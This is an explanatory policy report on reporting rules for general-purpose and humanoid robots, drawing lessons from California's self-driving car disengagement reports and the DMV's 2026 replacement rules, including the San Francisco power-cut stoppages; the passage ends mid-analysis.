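# Incident and Intervention Reporting for General-Purpose Robots: What Self-Driving Car Reports Revealed and Hid, and How to Design Rules for Homes and Warehouses

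## What reporting rules are for, and which robots are at issue

An incident-reporting rule requires a company to tell a public authority when one of its machines hurts someone, damages something or fails in a way the rule specifies. Employers and drug makers have worked under similar rules for decades. Since 2014, California has required reports from companies that test self-driving cars, and since 2021 the US federal government has required reports of crashes involving these cars. Both sets of rules are useful precedents for general-purpose robots, which are now entering factories, shops and, in small numbers, homes.

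A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot, often with arms, that can do many physical tasks. This definition excludes robot vacuum cleaners and welding arms bolted to a factory floor. Many general-purpose robots are roughly human-shaped and are called humanoids, although industry statistics also count some wheeled machines as humanoids.

### The robots and their work

The Galbot S1 is an example of a warehouse robot. It has wheels and two arms, and its Chinese maker launched it in January 2026 for heavy loads in industry and logistics, according to Counterpoint Research's market survey *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The Figure 03 is a household humanoid that the US company Figure AI placed in real homes for early testing in late 2025. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) describes it as having foam-padded limbs and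 responding to commands in ordinary language. Anyone can already order the R1, a cheaper home-capable humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, for $4,900.

Counts of these robots differ. Counterpoint Research put worldwide shipments of humanoids in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, up nearly 300% from a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives that count alongside two others: 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and over 30,000, for Chinese makers alone, from a Chinese industry alliance. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, which DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reported on December 4, bring its total for the first nine months of 2026 to more than 38,000. Adding the count of over 18,000 for all of 2025 from the research firm IDC (2026) gives roughly 56,000 humanoids shipped from the start of 2025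 through September 2026, though the two firms may not count the same machines. Shipment figures also don't show how many robots are at work on a given day or for how many hours, which matters when calculating an accident rate.

Most humanoid robots do not work in warehouses or homes. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, entertainment, research and the collection of training data took more than 60% of shipments. Guiding and serving customers took about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%, or roughly 1,100 machines worldwide. That leaves at most about 3% for all other uses, including homes. Smart Analytics Global instead put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% for the same six months, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Part of the gap may come from the categories, since a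 robot that a shopping centre rents to dance for customers could count as entertainment or as commerce. Household robots are still rare by either count.

A trial at Mercedes-Benz is an example of the factory work. On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, the company tested the model on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid from the US maker Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose how long it ran or how many attempts it included.

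### Who controls the machine

Any accident report has to establish whether a person or the machine was in control. For cars, a common vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. A level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A level 2 system, known as level 2 driver assistance, does both, but the driver must watch the road at all times. From level 3 upwards the system does all the driving within stated conditions and is called an automated driving system (ADS). At level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a human driver could.

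People can also be involved from a distance, in two ways. In remote driving, or teleoperation, a remote operator directly controls the machine's movements, for example by closing their own hand to close the robot's. In remote assistance, the operator gives the machine information, advice or a new goal, but the machine still controls its own movements. For example, an operator might see through the robot's camera that a door is locked and mark another route on a map. An intervention is any act by which a human, on site or remote, stops, corrects, advises or takes over from a robot. The term therefore covers teleoperation, remote assistance and a colleague pressing the stop button.

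Humanoids do not yet have a settled scale like SAE's. A study group under the engineering association IEEE published a framework for humanoid standards in September 2025, and the part on classifying the robots was among the most heavily debated (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). Humanoids are already in use, but the group's leader, Aaron Prather, expected finished standards to take another 18 to 36 months, until sometime between spring 2027 and autumn 2028.

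### Accidents that became public

In late December 2025, a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot popular with researchers and performers, kicked an engineer during a test in China while copying a person's movements in real time. A video of the kick spread widely, helped by a comment from Elon Musk. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an online monitor that gathers press articles about AI accidents and adds machine-written summaries. Its entry on the case, OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, contains several inconsistencies. The monitor labels nearly all the articles about the kick as an "incident" because the engineer was in pain, but labels one a "hazard" because that article reported no injury. The summaries also differ on the cause, which one gives as a technical delay that mistimed the movement and another as a misjudged distance.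 One headline calls the victim the robot's teleoperator, which would mean he was steering the robot when it kicked him.

Members of the public have been hurt as well. A humanoid collided with an elderly spectator and injured them at a demonstration in Chengdu, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*. In a case reported in June 2026, a G1 performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a kindergarten boy in the abdomen when he leaned in close during a spinning kick. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) puts the force of such a kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object, and adds that the boy was reportedly not seriously hurt. In March, another G1 had injured a child at a festival in Shanxi by swinging its arm during a dance. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the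 Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot in the June case was functioning "as intended". They may well have been right, because the robot performed its routine, which did not account for a child coming close.

The kicks in the laboratory and at the amusement park became known because somebody filmed them, and the Chengdu collision became known through the press. Known accidents are therefore probably skewed toward places with onlookers. Some accidents would be expected at shows because many humanoids perform there, but shows also draw crowds with phones. There is no crowd to film a robot that strikes a worker in a warehouse aisle at night or an old man alone in his kitchen. The public record is therefore not enough to tell whether accidents in warehouses and homes have been rare or have mostly gone unseen.

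### Whether a rule for such robots exists

The United States seems to have no clear system for reporting accidents involving home robots. In March 2026, Ingold, who works in AI governance, reviewed the federal and state rules that a maker of home robots would face. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the main federal agency for the safety of consumer goods, had finalised no mandatory standard for consumer robots that use AI. Ingold also finds it "unclear which agency should receive, analyze, and act on such reports". Demaitre (2026) explains in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* that the Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots in July 2026, but it cited supply chains and cybersecurity rather than accidents. The ban has exemptions and does not affect models the commission had already authorised.

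The European Union has reporting duties that can apply to robots, but they are part of general laws on AI and products. China matters most here because, by Demaitre's account, it has shipped 80% to 90% of the world's humanoids. Neither Lim nor the OECD's entries on the Chinese accidents mentions a report to an authority. This is weak evidence, because a journalist covering a striking video has little reason to ask whether the accident was reported. China or another country may still have a rule of this kind.

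### Four purposes

People want accident reports for at least four reasons, and the reasons call for different reports.

Incident reports can serve four purposes. The first is to find defects. Engineers at the regulator or the manufacturer look for the same fault in several machines, and a handful of detailed accounts, with software versions and sensor records, can be enough. The second is to decide on permits. An authority judging whether one company may start, expand or continue needs everything relevant from that company and some assurance that nothing is missing. The third is to compare companies, which is harder because it takes reports from all of them, under the same definitions, and a measure of how much each company's robots worked. The fourth is to tell the public what has happened and whether to worry, which requires somebody to publish the reports soon and in language that a non-engineer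 can follow.

A report can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another. Suppose Unitree had filed a full account of the December kick, including the measured delay between the engineer's movement and the robot's copy of it. Engineers could have checked other G1s for the same delay. But a warehouse manager choosing between Unitree and its larger rival AgiBot could not have used the report to tell which company's robots hit people more often.

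### The parts of a reporting rule

Whatever its purpose, a reporting rule has to specify the same seven things, starting with who must report. For a car, one company is usually the obvious choice. But in the Mercedes-Benz trial, Apptronik made the robot, Google DeepMind supplied the software that moved it, and Mercedes-Benz ran the factory, so each would have known something about an accident that the other two did not. In a home, the only witness may be the owner, who has no staff to handle reporting.

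A reporting rule also needs a trigger, the fact that makes an event reportable, such as a hospital visit or damage above a set sum. The Xinjiang kick would be reportable if the trigger were any forceful contact with a person, but not if it were a malfunction, at least on the engineers' view that the robot worked as intended. Ingold would also include near misses, events that caused no harm but could easily have done so, along with privacy violations, cybersecurity incidents and unexpected autonomous behaviour. But a wider trigger covers more behaviour that is merely careful. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid built by the US company Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner, and a rule that made every sudden stop reportable would give that robot a very bad record.

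Deadlines vary with the urgency of the harm. US employers must report a death at work within 8 hours, and Ingold also cites a 72-hour limit for serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. A short deadline gets the authority to the scene while the evidence is fresh, but the first report contains little, so it is usually followed by a second.

A report normally combines fixed fields, such as the date, the model and the injury, with a narrative that describes what happened in free text. The fields are easy to count, but the causes tend to be in the narrative. The December kick shows why a robot report would need a field for who was in control. It also shows why the narrative would need a machine log to support it, because the press could not agree on whether the fault lay in timing or in distance.

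Exposure is the amount of activity against which events are counted, for instance miles driven or robot-hours, and it is the denominator of any rate:

rate = number of reportable events ÷ exposure

Without it, a count can be badly misleading. Three of the accidents above involved a G1, which might mean that the robot is unusually dangerous. It might also mean very little, because Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, most of them G1s by Counterpoint's account, and many of them perform in front of crowds. The Mercedes-Benz success rate of 96% has a similar weakness. It could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts or 9,600 in 10,000, and the second would be far stronger evidence.

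Somebody also has to check the reports, because a company that reports on itself has an interest in leaving things out, or at least in choosing the milder reading of a doubtful case. An authority can compare the company's reports with hospital records, police reports or the robot's own logs, and can fine the company for omissions. For the accidents in China, videos that bystanders happened to take have served as a partial check.

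The last part is publication. An authority may publish every report, only totals, or nothing. Companies often ask it to withhold passages as confidential business information, meaning material whose release would hurt them commercially. The claim is sometimes fair, as when a narrative describes a sensor in enough detail for a competitor to copy it. But if the authority withholds the narrative, the public sees only a date, a model name and a box marked "minor injury", and can't learn, for example, that a child was standing within reach of the robot's foot.

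## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

From 2014 to April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements. A disengagement was, roughly, any time the self-driving mode switched off because the technology failed or safety required it. No other state required such figures in the early years, so journalists and analysts used California's to rank companies, although the DMV advised against it. The reports are the closest precedent for a rule requiring counts of human interventions in a robot's work.

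### What the rule counted

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a switch-off of the self-driving mode if it followed a detected failure of the technology, or if safety required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". For cars with nobody at the wheel, companies had to report a switch-off if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

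The company had to judge whether either situation had occurred. The rule did not define a failure or specify who had to detect it. If a car braked hard for a plastic bag and the driver took over, one engineer might call the braking a perception failure and another might call it cautious driving. The rule also did not specify how near a danger had to be before safety "required" a takeover, and a driver who takes over early may never learn whether the car would have avoided the danger. A company that read "immediate" strictly could leave out every takeover made from courtesy or mild doubt and still claim to follow the rule.

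Each annual report covered December to November and had to give the miles each car drove each month. For each disengagement, the company also had to give the type of road, say who or what ended the self-driving mode (the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and describe the facts in language a non-technical person could follow. But the DMV supplied no list of causes to choose from, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) points out, so each company used its own words.

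Results varied widely in the reports covering 2016, which were published in 2017. The nonprofit Consumer Watchdog's *California Robot Car Disengagement Reports Show Technology Not Ready for Safe Deployment* lists the figures below; the last column divides one by the other.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Google's former car unit) | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
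| BMW | 638 | 1 | 638 |
| Ford | 590 | 3 | 197 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 28 | 146 |
| Cruise (General Motors) | 10,015 | 284 | 35 |
| Delphi | 3,125 | 178 | 18 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 3 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 2 |
| Bosch | 981 | 1,442 | 0.7 |

Bosch, a German parts supplier, accounts for more than half of the 2,578 disengagements. None of them ended in an accident, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. By disengagement rate, BMW's cars were about 300 times as good as Mercedes-Benz's, but BMW's rate is based on a single disengagement in 638 miles. A year later Bosch again reported a very high rate. It told Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, that it used its three Californian cars to test rare and difficult situations. Testing of that kind should produce many disengagements.

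The last report came out on February 20, 2026. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Nearly 4.2 million of those miles were driverless, according to a background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But the rule had always covered only testing, and a company with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, did not have to report disengagements during that service. Waymo had such a permit and carried passengers for 32.3 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so by the end the reports probably left out a large share of the state's self-driving.

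### Baidu against Waymo

In the figures for 2019, the Chinese technology company Baidu replaced Waymo at the top of the ranking. TechNode's *Baidu tops California's new self driving report* (2020) lists six disengagements in 108,300 miles for Baidu's four cars. Waymo's 153 cars drove 1.45 million miles and disengaged once every 13,219 miles, which implies about 110 disengagements.

Baidu: 108,300 ÷ 6 = 18,050 miles per disengagement

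Waymo: 1,450,000 ÷ 110 ≈ 13,200 miles per disengagement

Baidu's lead over Waymo is about 37%, but it is based on six disengagements. If Baidu's cars had matched Waymo's rate, they would have averaged 108,300 ÷ 13,219, or about 8.2 disengagements, over the same distance. Assuming that disengagements happen independently and at random, a company with that average would have six or fewer about 29% of the time. The Robot Report's *Self driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* lists Cruise at 12,221 miles per disengagement, so three more disengagements that year would have dropped Baidu to third, behind Waymo and Cruise.

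More miles would have reduced the effect of luck, but not the effect of differences in roads, test plans and how companies counted disengagements. Baidu's self-driving unit also called comparisons between companies "not that meaningful", according to the South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?*, and recommended using the data to follow one company over time.

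Baidu's own record is another reason not to use the reports that way. Its cars disengaged once every 205 miles in 2018, according to TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self driving supremacy* (2020), so the 2019 figure was an 88-fold improvement in one year. Baidu attributed the improvement to a rapid expansion of its testing over three years. The software may have improved a great deal, but such a large change in one year suggests that the testing or the counting changed too.

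### How the number could move while safety stood still

The choice of roads is the simplest example. Cruise told the DMV that it drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 test miles in 2017 in San Francisco. In 2016, Waymo drove most of its California miles on suburban streets in and around Mountain View. Both companies disclosed this, and their disengagement rates could differ without either company manipulating anything. The law firm Fenwick (2020) reports a more serious charge, that some companies made their test routes easier over time so that the numbers would look like progress. It names no company and offers no evidence, so the charge remains a suspicion.

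Companies could also test in another state. Waymo's Californian mileage fell by about 45% in 2017 while it expanded around Phoenix, Arizona. It drove nearly two million miles nationwide that year, so California's report covered less than a fifth of its driving. Leaving out the other miles can bias a company's disengagement rate in either direction. Fenwick quotes the radio reporter Jack Stewart on a company that tests a new and faulty version of its software near its Californian headquarters while a mature version carries customers smoothly in Arizona. Its Californian rate would make the company look worse than it is.

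Companies also differed in how they reported routine and planned takeovers. Nissan did not count switching the system off at the start or end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia did, according to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*. In one of its reports, Cruise listed only disengagements from what it called "planned tests". As Fenwick points out, "planned" could mean that engineers had deliberately created a fault to see what the car would do, or just that the software was so immature that they expected it to fail.

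A company can also change the threshold at which a takeover counts or at which the car disengages by itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists this among the reasons a falling disengagement rate need not mean a better system. Apple's cars disengaged about once every 1.1 miles in 2018, over 79,745 miles, and 64 times in 7,544 miles in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. The average distance between disengagements rose roughly a hundredfold, to about 118 miles, in a year in which Apple cut its testing by nine-tenths. Better software, easier routes or a stricter definition of what counts could each have contributed, and the two rates alone can't show how much each did.

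Simulation let companies reconsider a takeover afterward. In its report for 2015, Google described replaying 69 takeovers in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. According to 9to5Google, the car would have touched something in 13 cases, and Google's system would have been at fault in 10 of them, two of which involved traffic cones. Google disclosed all of these numbers, but another company could have used simulation to decide whether safety had "required" each takeover, and reported only 13 events, or 10, instead of 69. The DMV evidently saw this risk. When it proposed a new version of the rule in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), it wanted companies to report a disengagement even if they later found by simulation that it had been unnecessary.

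Most worryingly, a test driver might hesitate to take over because doing so would worsen the company's figures. Chris Urmson, who heads the self-driving company Aurora and once led Google's project, warned of an "odd incentive" that puts pressure on drivers, in an interview carried by Claims Journal. The commentator Brad Templeton went further in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), arguing that the metric pushed companies toward unsafe testing. Neither cites a driver who held back for this reason. Takeovers may also decline for a harmless reason, since drivers who have come to trust a car will take over less often even if its software hasn't changed.

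### What Cruise left out

Cruise's annual report listed four disengagements for November 2017 but left out a takeover that the company had already confirmed to Jalopnik. On November 22, a Cruise test car named Pickle was crossing a crosswalk in San Francisco when the light turned red, and the driver took control and drove on through the intersection. A bystander posted about it on Twitter, and Cruise told Jalopnik that the driver had wanted to avoid blocking the crosswalk. Cruise argued that the reporting rule covered only system failures and takeovers for immediate safety, and that this was neither.

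Jalopnik disagreed with Cruise's reading of the definition. That reading is defensible, since briefly blocking a crosswalk may be more a nuisance than a danger, and nothing in the exchange proves that Cruise meant to mislead. But the public learned of the takeover only because someone was watching. The same report attributed none of Cruise's 105 disengagements that year to a failure of the technology, so whether each one counted depended on the company's view of what safety required.

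An unnamed person involved in Cruise's testing had made a much larger claim a year earlier to the news site The Information, as Jalopnik recounts. In November 2016 Cruise had reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco, and declined to explain "qualifying". The person said a single car would normally have four or five safety-related disengagements within several dozen miles, a rate that would produce well over a hundred in 2,300 miles. If that is true, Cruise was leaving out nearly all of them, but the claim remains unconfirmed by any log or second witness.

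Bigelow also found in the state's files that Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements in both September and October 2017. It had 12 disengagements from September to November, four of them in November, which leaves eight for the first two months and implies at least ten crashes. Another driver can hit a stationary test car from behind, which is a reportable crash but may give the test driver no reason to take over. Cruise partly blamed the difficulty of driving in San Francisco. Still, anyone who took its falling disengagement rate as a sign of fewer dangerous moments had to explain why its crashes were not falling too. A crash with damage also leaves physical evidence, and the decision to report it depends less on the company's judgment than the decision to report a disengagement.

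### Which cars were autonomous

A company did not have to report disengagements, however they were defined, if its cars did not count as autonomous. The reports covered only systems at level 3 or above on the SAE scale, which excluded all level 2 driver assistance.

The boundary is clear for a finished product but hard to see in a prototype. A test driver in a prototype robotaxi sits behind the wheel and watches the road, just as a driver using a level 2 system does. An observer could not tell the two cars apart, because they differ in what the engineers intend the finished system to do. If the regulator relies on the company's description of that intent, the company can choose whether the rule applies.

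California's reports revealed little about Tesla because it developed its software mainly on customers' cars. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles for 2016, then no autonomous test miles for 2017. Jalopnik notes that Tesla instead described "shadow-testing", in which it collected data from semi-autonomous cars that customers were already driving. For 2019 it reported one 12-mile journey around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. That year Tesla was promising a fully self-driving version of its Autopilot driver-assistance system and gathering data for it from customers' cars around the world, but California's count included none of those miles.

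The DMV later tightened its definition of an autonomous vehicle. Its 2025 proposal covered vehicles "designed with the goal" of operating without a person's control or monitoring, so a prototype could count as autonomous while somebody still supervised it. The department could also use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle was autonomous. The *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules gives the company's demonstrations, reports from other regulators and press coverage as examples. A company that shows its car driving itself in a promotional video would now find it harder to tell the DMV that the same car has only driver assistance.

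### What researchers learned from the data

Academics relied heavily on the reports because few companies published anything else. The review in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* notes that two 2018 studies, by Favarò and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues, found that total disengagements rose with total test mileage, which is unsurprising because a car that drives further has more chances to disengage. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used the dates of individual events and the monthly mileage of each car from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo and Cruise each drove more than a million miles in that time, with roughly one disengagement per 10,000 miles. The researchers had to convert the first year's reports by hand because the DMV had published them as PDFs.

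Separating disengagements started by the car from those started by the driver was more useful. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes earlier research in which automatic disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, while manual ones stayed frequent, and takes this as a sign that people still did not trust the technology. But a 2016 study by Dixit and colleagues found that the monthly numbers of automatic and manual disengagements rose and fell together, which *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* interprets as a sign that drivers did trust the cars. Both interpretations are guesses about trust based on disengagement counts. Drivers may also have disengaged often because their company told them to take over at the slightest doubt, and the reports did not include such instructions.

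Causes were even harder to analyze. Each research team had to invent its own categories, so one team's "perception" problems might not match another's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that researchers can't identify the underlying cause of a failure from the public data, though they could with access to the car's logs. In the reports Fenwick examined, the most common explanation was "perception discrepancy", which had no settled meaning, and Toyota's research institute described almost all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement".

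The reports for 2015 to 2017 also gave drivers' reaction times, measured from the car's alert to the moment the driver took manual control. Several studies used these times. The later text of the rule does not require them, although response speed matters a good deal for any machine that depends on a person to step in.

### The argument over the metric

Waymo's public view of the figures changed within a year. In February 2019, it published a chart of its falling disengagement rate, then one per 11,017 miles, and wrote that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job" (Waymo, 2019). After the next set of reports, in which Baidu had a lower rate, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's abilities. The timing is awkward, but Waymo was right that the figures did not show which company was better.

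Kyle Vogt, who founded Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. He described the reports as "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and suggested that regulators would learn more from large amounts of raw video. Fenwick adds that the rule rewarded road miles over simulation, where engineers can run the same software through far more situations. A company that deliberately practised difficult manoeuvres would also look less ready than a competitor that avoided them. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thought some of the companies' objections were valid but called others "disingenuous", because the companies did not explain their disengagements properly.

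John Simpson, who led Consumer Watchdog's work on the subject, defended the reports. He argued that without California's rules the public could not learn what happened "when companies use public roads as their private laboratories", and pointed out that other states required nothing comparable. This was a strong argument, at least until federal crash reporting began in 2021. But Consumer Watchdog was careless when it told readers that Waymo's technology had "failed" 124 times in 2016, because California's definition of a disengagement also covered drivers who took over for safety when nothing had broken.

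Much of this dispute arose because the industry and the DMV had different uses of the reports in mind. The industry criticized them as a way to compare companies, which the DMV had never claimed they were. The DMV used them to talk with each company about problems and to help judge its application to test without a driver. If a label was vague, the DMV could ask the company about it, and it sometimes did. According to Consumer Watchdog, it made eight companies, including Waymo and Cruise, clarify their reports for 2017. In another year it revoked the testing permits of two companies that had failed to file. A missing report is easy to detect, but the rule did not give the DMV the car's own record of every takeover, so the department had no routine way to find takeovers that a company had decided not to count.

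### The repeal

In April 2025 the DMV proposed a revised rule that would have required monthly reports, with standard categories in place of each company's own wording. The new definition of a disengagement would have covered any occasion when the test driver judged it "appropriate" to switch off the self-driving mode, except during planned tests or at the edge of the area where the system could operate. Companies could no longer have used Cruise's argument about the crosswalk, because reporting would no longer have depended on whether safety required the takeover.

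The industry opposed this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' association, had already questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety when it commented on an earlier draft. By December 2025 the DMV had changed its mind, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supported replacing disengagement reports altogether. The final rules, approved on April 28, 2026, instead require companies to report system failures, driverless cars stuck in traffic lanes, hard braking and miles driven.

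The department explained that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. It accepted the companies' argument that many disengagements happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially when a test driver is in the car, and do not indicate a failure. A complete count of takeovers would have been more consistent, but it would have made a company whose drivers were quick to step in look worse than one whose drivers waited.

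The *Final Statement of Reasons* also describes the old rule too broadly, as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The rule covered a switch-off only after a failure or when safety required it, so a company could lawfully leave out a routine one. The DMV's description fits its own abandoned proposal of April 2025 much better than the rule actually in force. It also fits what some companies chose to file, such as Nvidia's switch-offs at the end of a drive. The routine events that the DMV complained of were in the data partly because companies had read the definition differently, and a clearer definition could have addressed that without a repeal.

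## What California now collects instead

On April 28, 2026, California's DMV adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with several narrower counts and require companies to give the state their federal crash reports. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers testing, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial service and cars sold to the public.

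| Measure | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly | None | Quarterly, level 3 only |
| Immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly, levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |

A company with nothing to report for a period must still file a report, so the DMV can tell a month with no reportable events from a missing report. The DMV can also suspend a company's deployment permit for submitting misleading data.

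### Takeovers after a system failure

The first measure is the most similar to the old disengagement report. A company must report each time a test driver took over because of a system failure. The rule defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". The malfunction can be in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, and degraded performance counts. Each report gives the time, the coordinates, a cause from a fixed list of nine, such as software, weather or construction, and a plain-language description. The company must report the failure even if a simulation later shows that it would have ended harmlessly.

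The fixed list should make causes easier to compare, but each company still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a test car does not slow for a pedestrian because its software misjudged where the pedestrian was going, and the driver brakes. Every sensor and computer worked. One company might report degraded performance, while another might argue that nothing malfunctioned and the driver was being careful. The old rule would have covered this takeover because safety required it. The new rule has no such test, so it is narrower in this respect.

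The DMV may demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a failure. The data helps the DMV check a report it already has but does little to reveal a takeover the company left out, a weakness the old rule also had.

### Hard braking

Hard braking leaves much less to judgment, because the car's own measurements settle whether an event counts. A company must report braking by the driving system that meets all of these conditions:

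- the car loses at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph) of speed
- it slows at more than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds
- the road has a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

For example, a van pulls out in front of a test car travelling at the 40 mph speed limit. The car brakes at 6 m/s² for 0.7 seconds.

Speed lost: 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 m/s

The car slows to about 31 mph, and the company must report the event. If the car instead brakes at 4.9 m/s² for two seconds, the result is different.

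Speed lost: 4.9 × 2 = 9.8 m/s

The car has now lost 22 mph, more than twice as much speed, but the company does not have to report the braking because it never exceeded 5 m/s².

A company could therefore lower its count by making its software brake slightly more gently, which passengers would like but could be dangerous when a pedestrian steps into the road. It could also test on slower streets. Because only braking by the driving system counts, an event is left out if the test driver brakes first. The company would have to report that takeover only if it decided that the system had failed.

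A low count is not always good, either, since hard braking is sometimes the right response. The reports make this easier to judge by giving the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and the closing speed. Companies can also answer "no recognized object", which should help the DMV find cars that brake when nothing is there. Such braking can cause rear-end crashes, which made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study that the California State Assembly cites. But the DMV dropped a proposal to make companies applying for driverless testing permits explain each event and what they did about it, because collecting the explanations would take too much manual work.

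The larger gap is that companies stop filing regular reports on braking events once they move from testing to commercial deployment. A company must submit the previous 12 months of these events when it applies to deploy its cars, but if a later software update made its robotaxis brake more often, the reports would not show it.

### Miles and crashes

Companies must now report the miles each car drives in autonomous mode in commercial service as well as in testing. This lets the DMV measure exposure for commercial driving, which disengagement reports left out. Companies have almost no room for judgment when counting miles, but the total does not separate freeways from city streets, so a company can still improve its rates by driving more easy miles.

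For crashes, California uses the federal government's definitions and deadlines. Companies with any type of permit must file the full federal report with the state, and must keep doing so in the June 2025 format if the federal government withdraws its order. They must also certify that each car stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in a form that nobody can overwrite. The data must be kept for three years, and the DMV can request such data to check a company's account of a crash.

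### Stuck cars and the San Francisco power cut

An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or a human drives it, on site or remotely. The DMV had previously learned of such stops only through social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. Each report must now give the time, the place, how many minutes the car stood before a human drove it, what staff tried first and how the car finally left. The company must also state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was stuck within 50 metres of another of its cars. Makers of privately owned cars may leave out the date, place and vehicle number, presumably to protect the owners' privacy, but this makes their reports hard to check against outside records.

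A power cut in San Francisco shows why a count of stuck cars is useful. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But as the evening went on, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

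Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, an average of about two long stops per car. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have needed to free one car before another could move. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

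Crash and disengagement reports would have missed nearly all of this, because a car waiting at a junction has not crashed and Waymo did not have to report disengagements in commercial service. The figure of 1,593 came from data that Waymo gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services separately from the DMV. The Voice of San Francisco, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that Waymo had refused to disclose the figure at an administrative hearing in January 2026, calling it a trade secret, and that a judge reprimanded the company for refusing.

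The new immobilization reports would also have missed most of the stops. The transportation authority counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand, and these are the stops most likely to meet the definition of an immobilization.

63 ÷ 1,593 ≈ 4%

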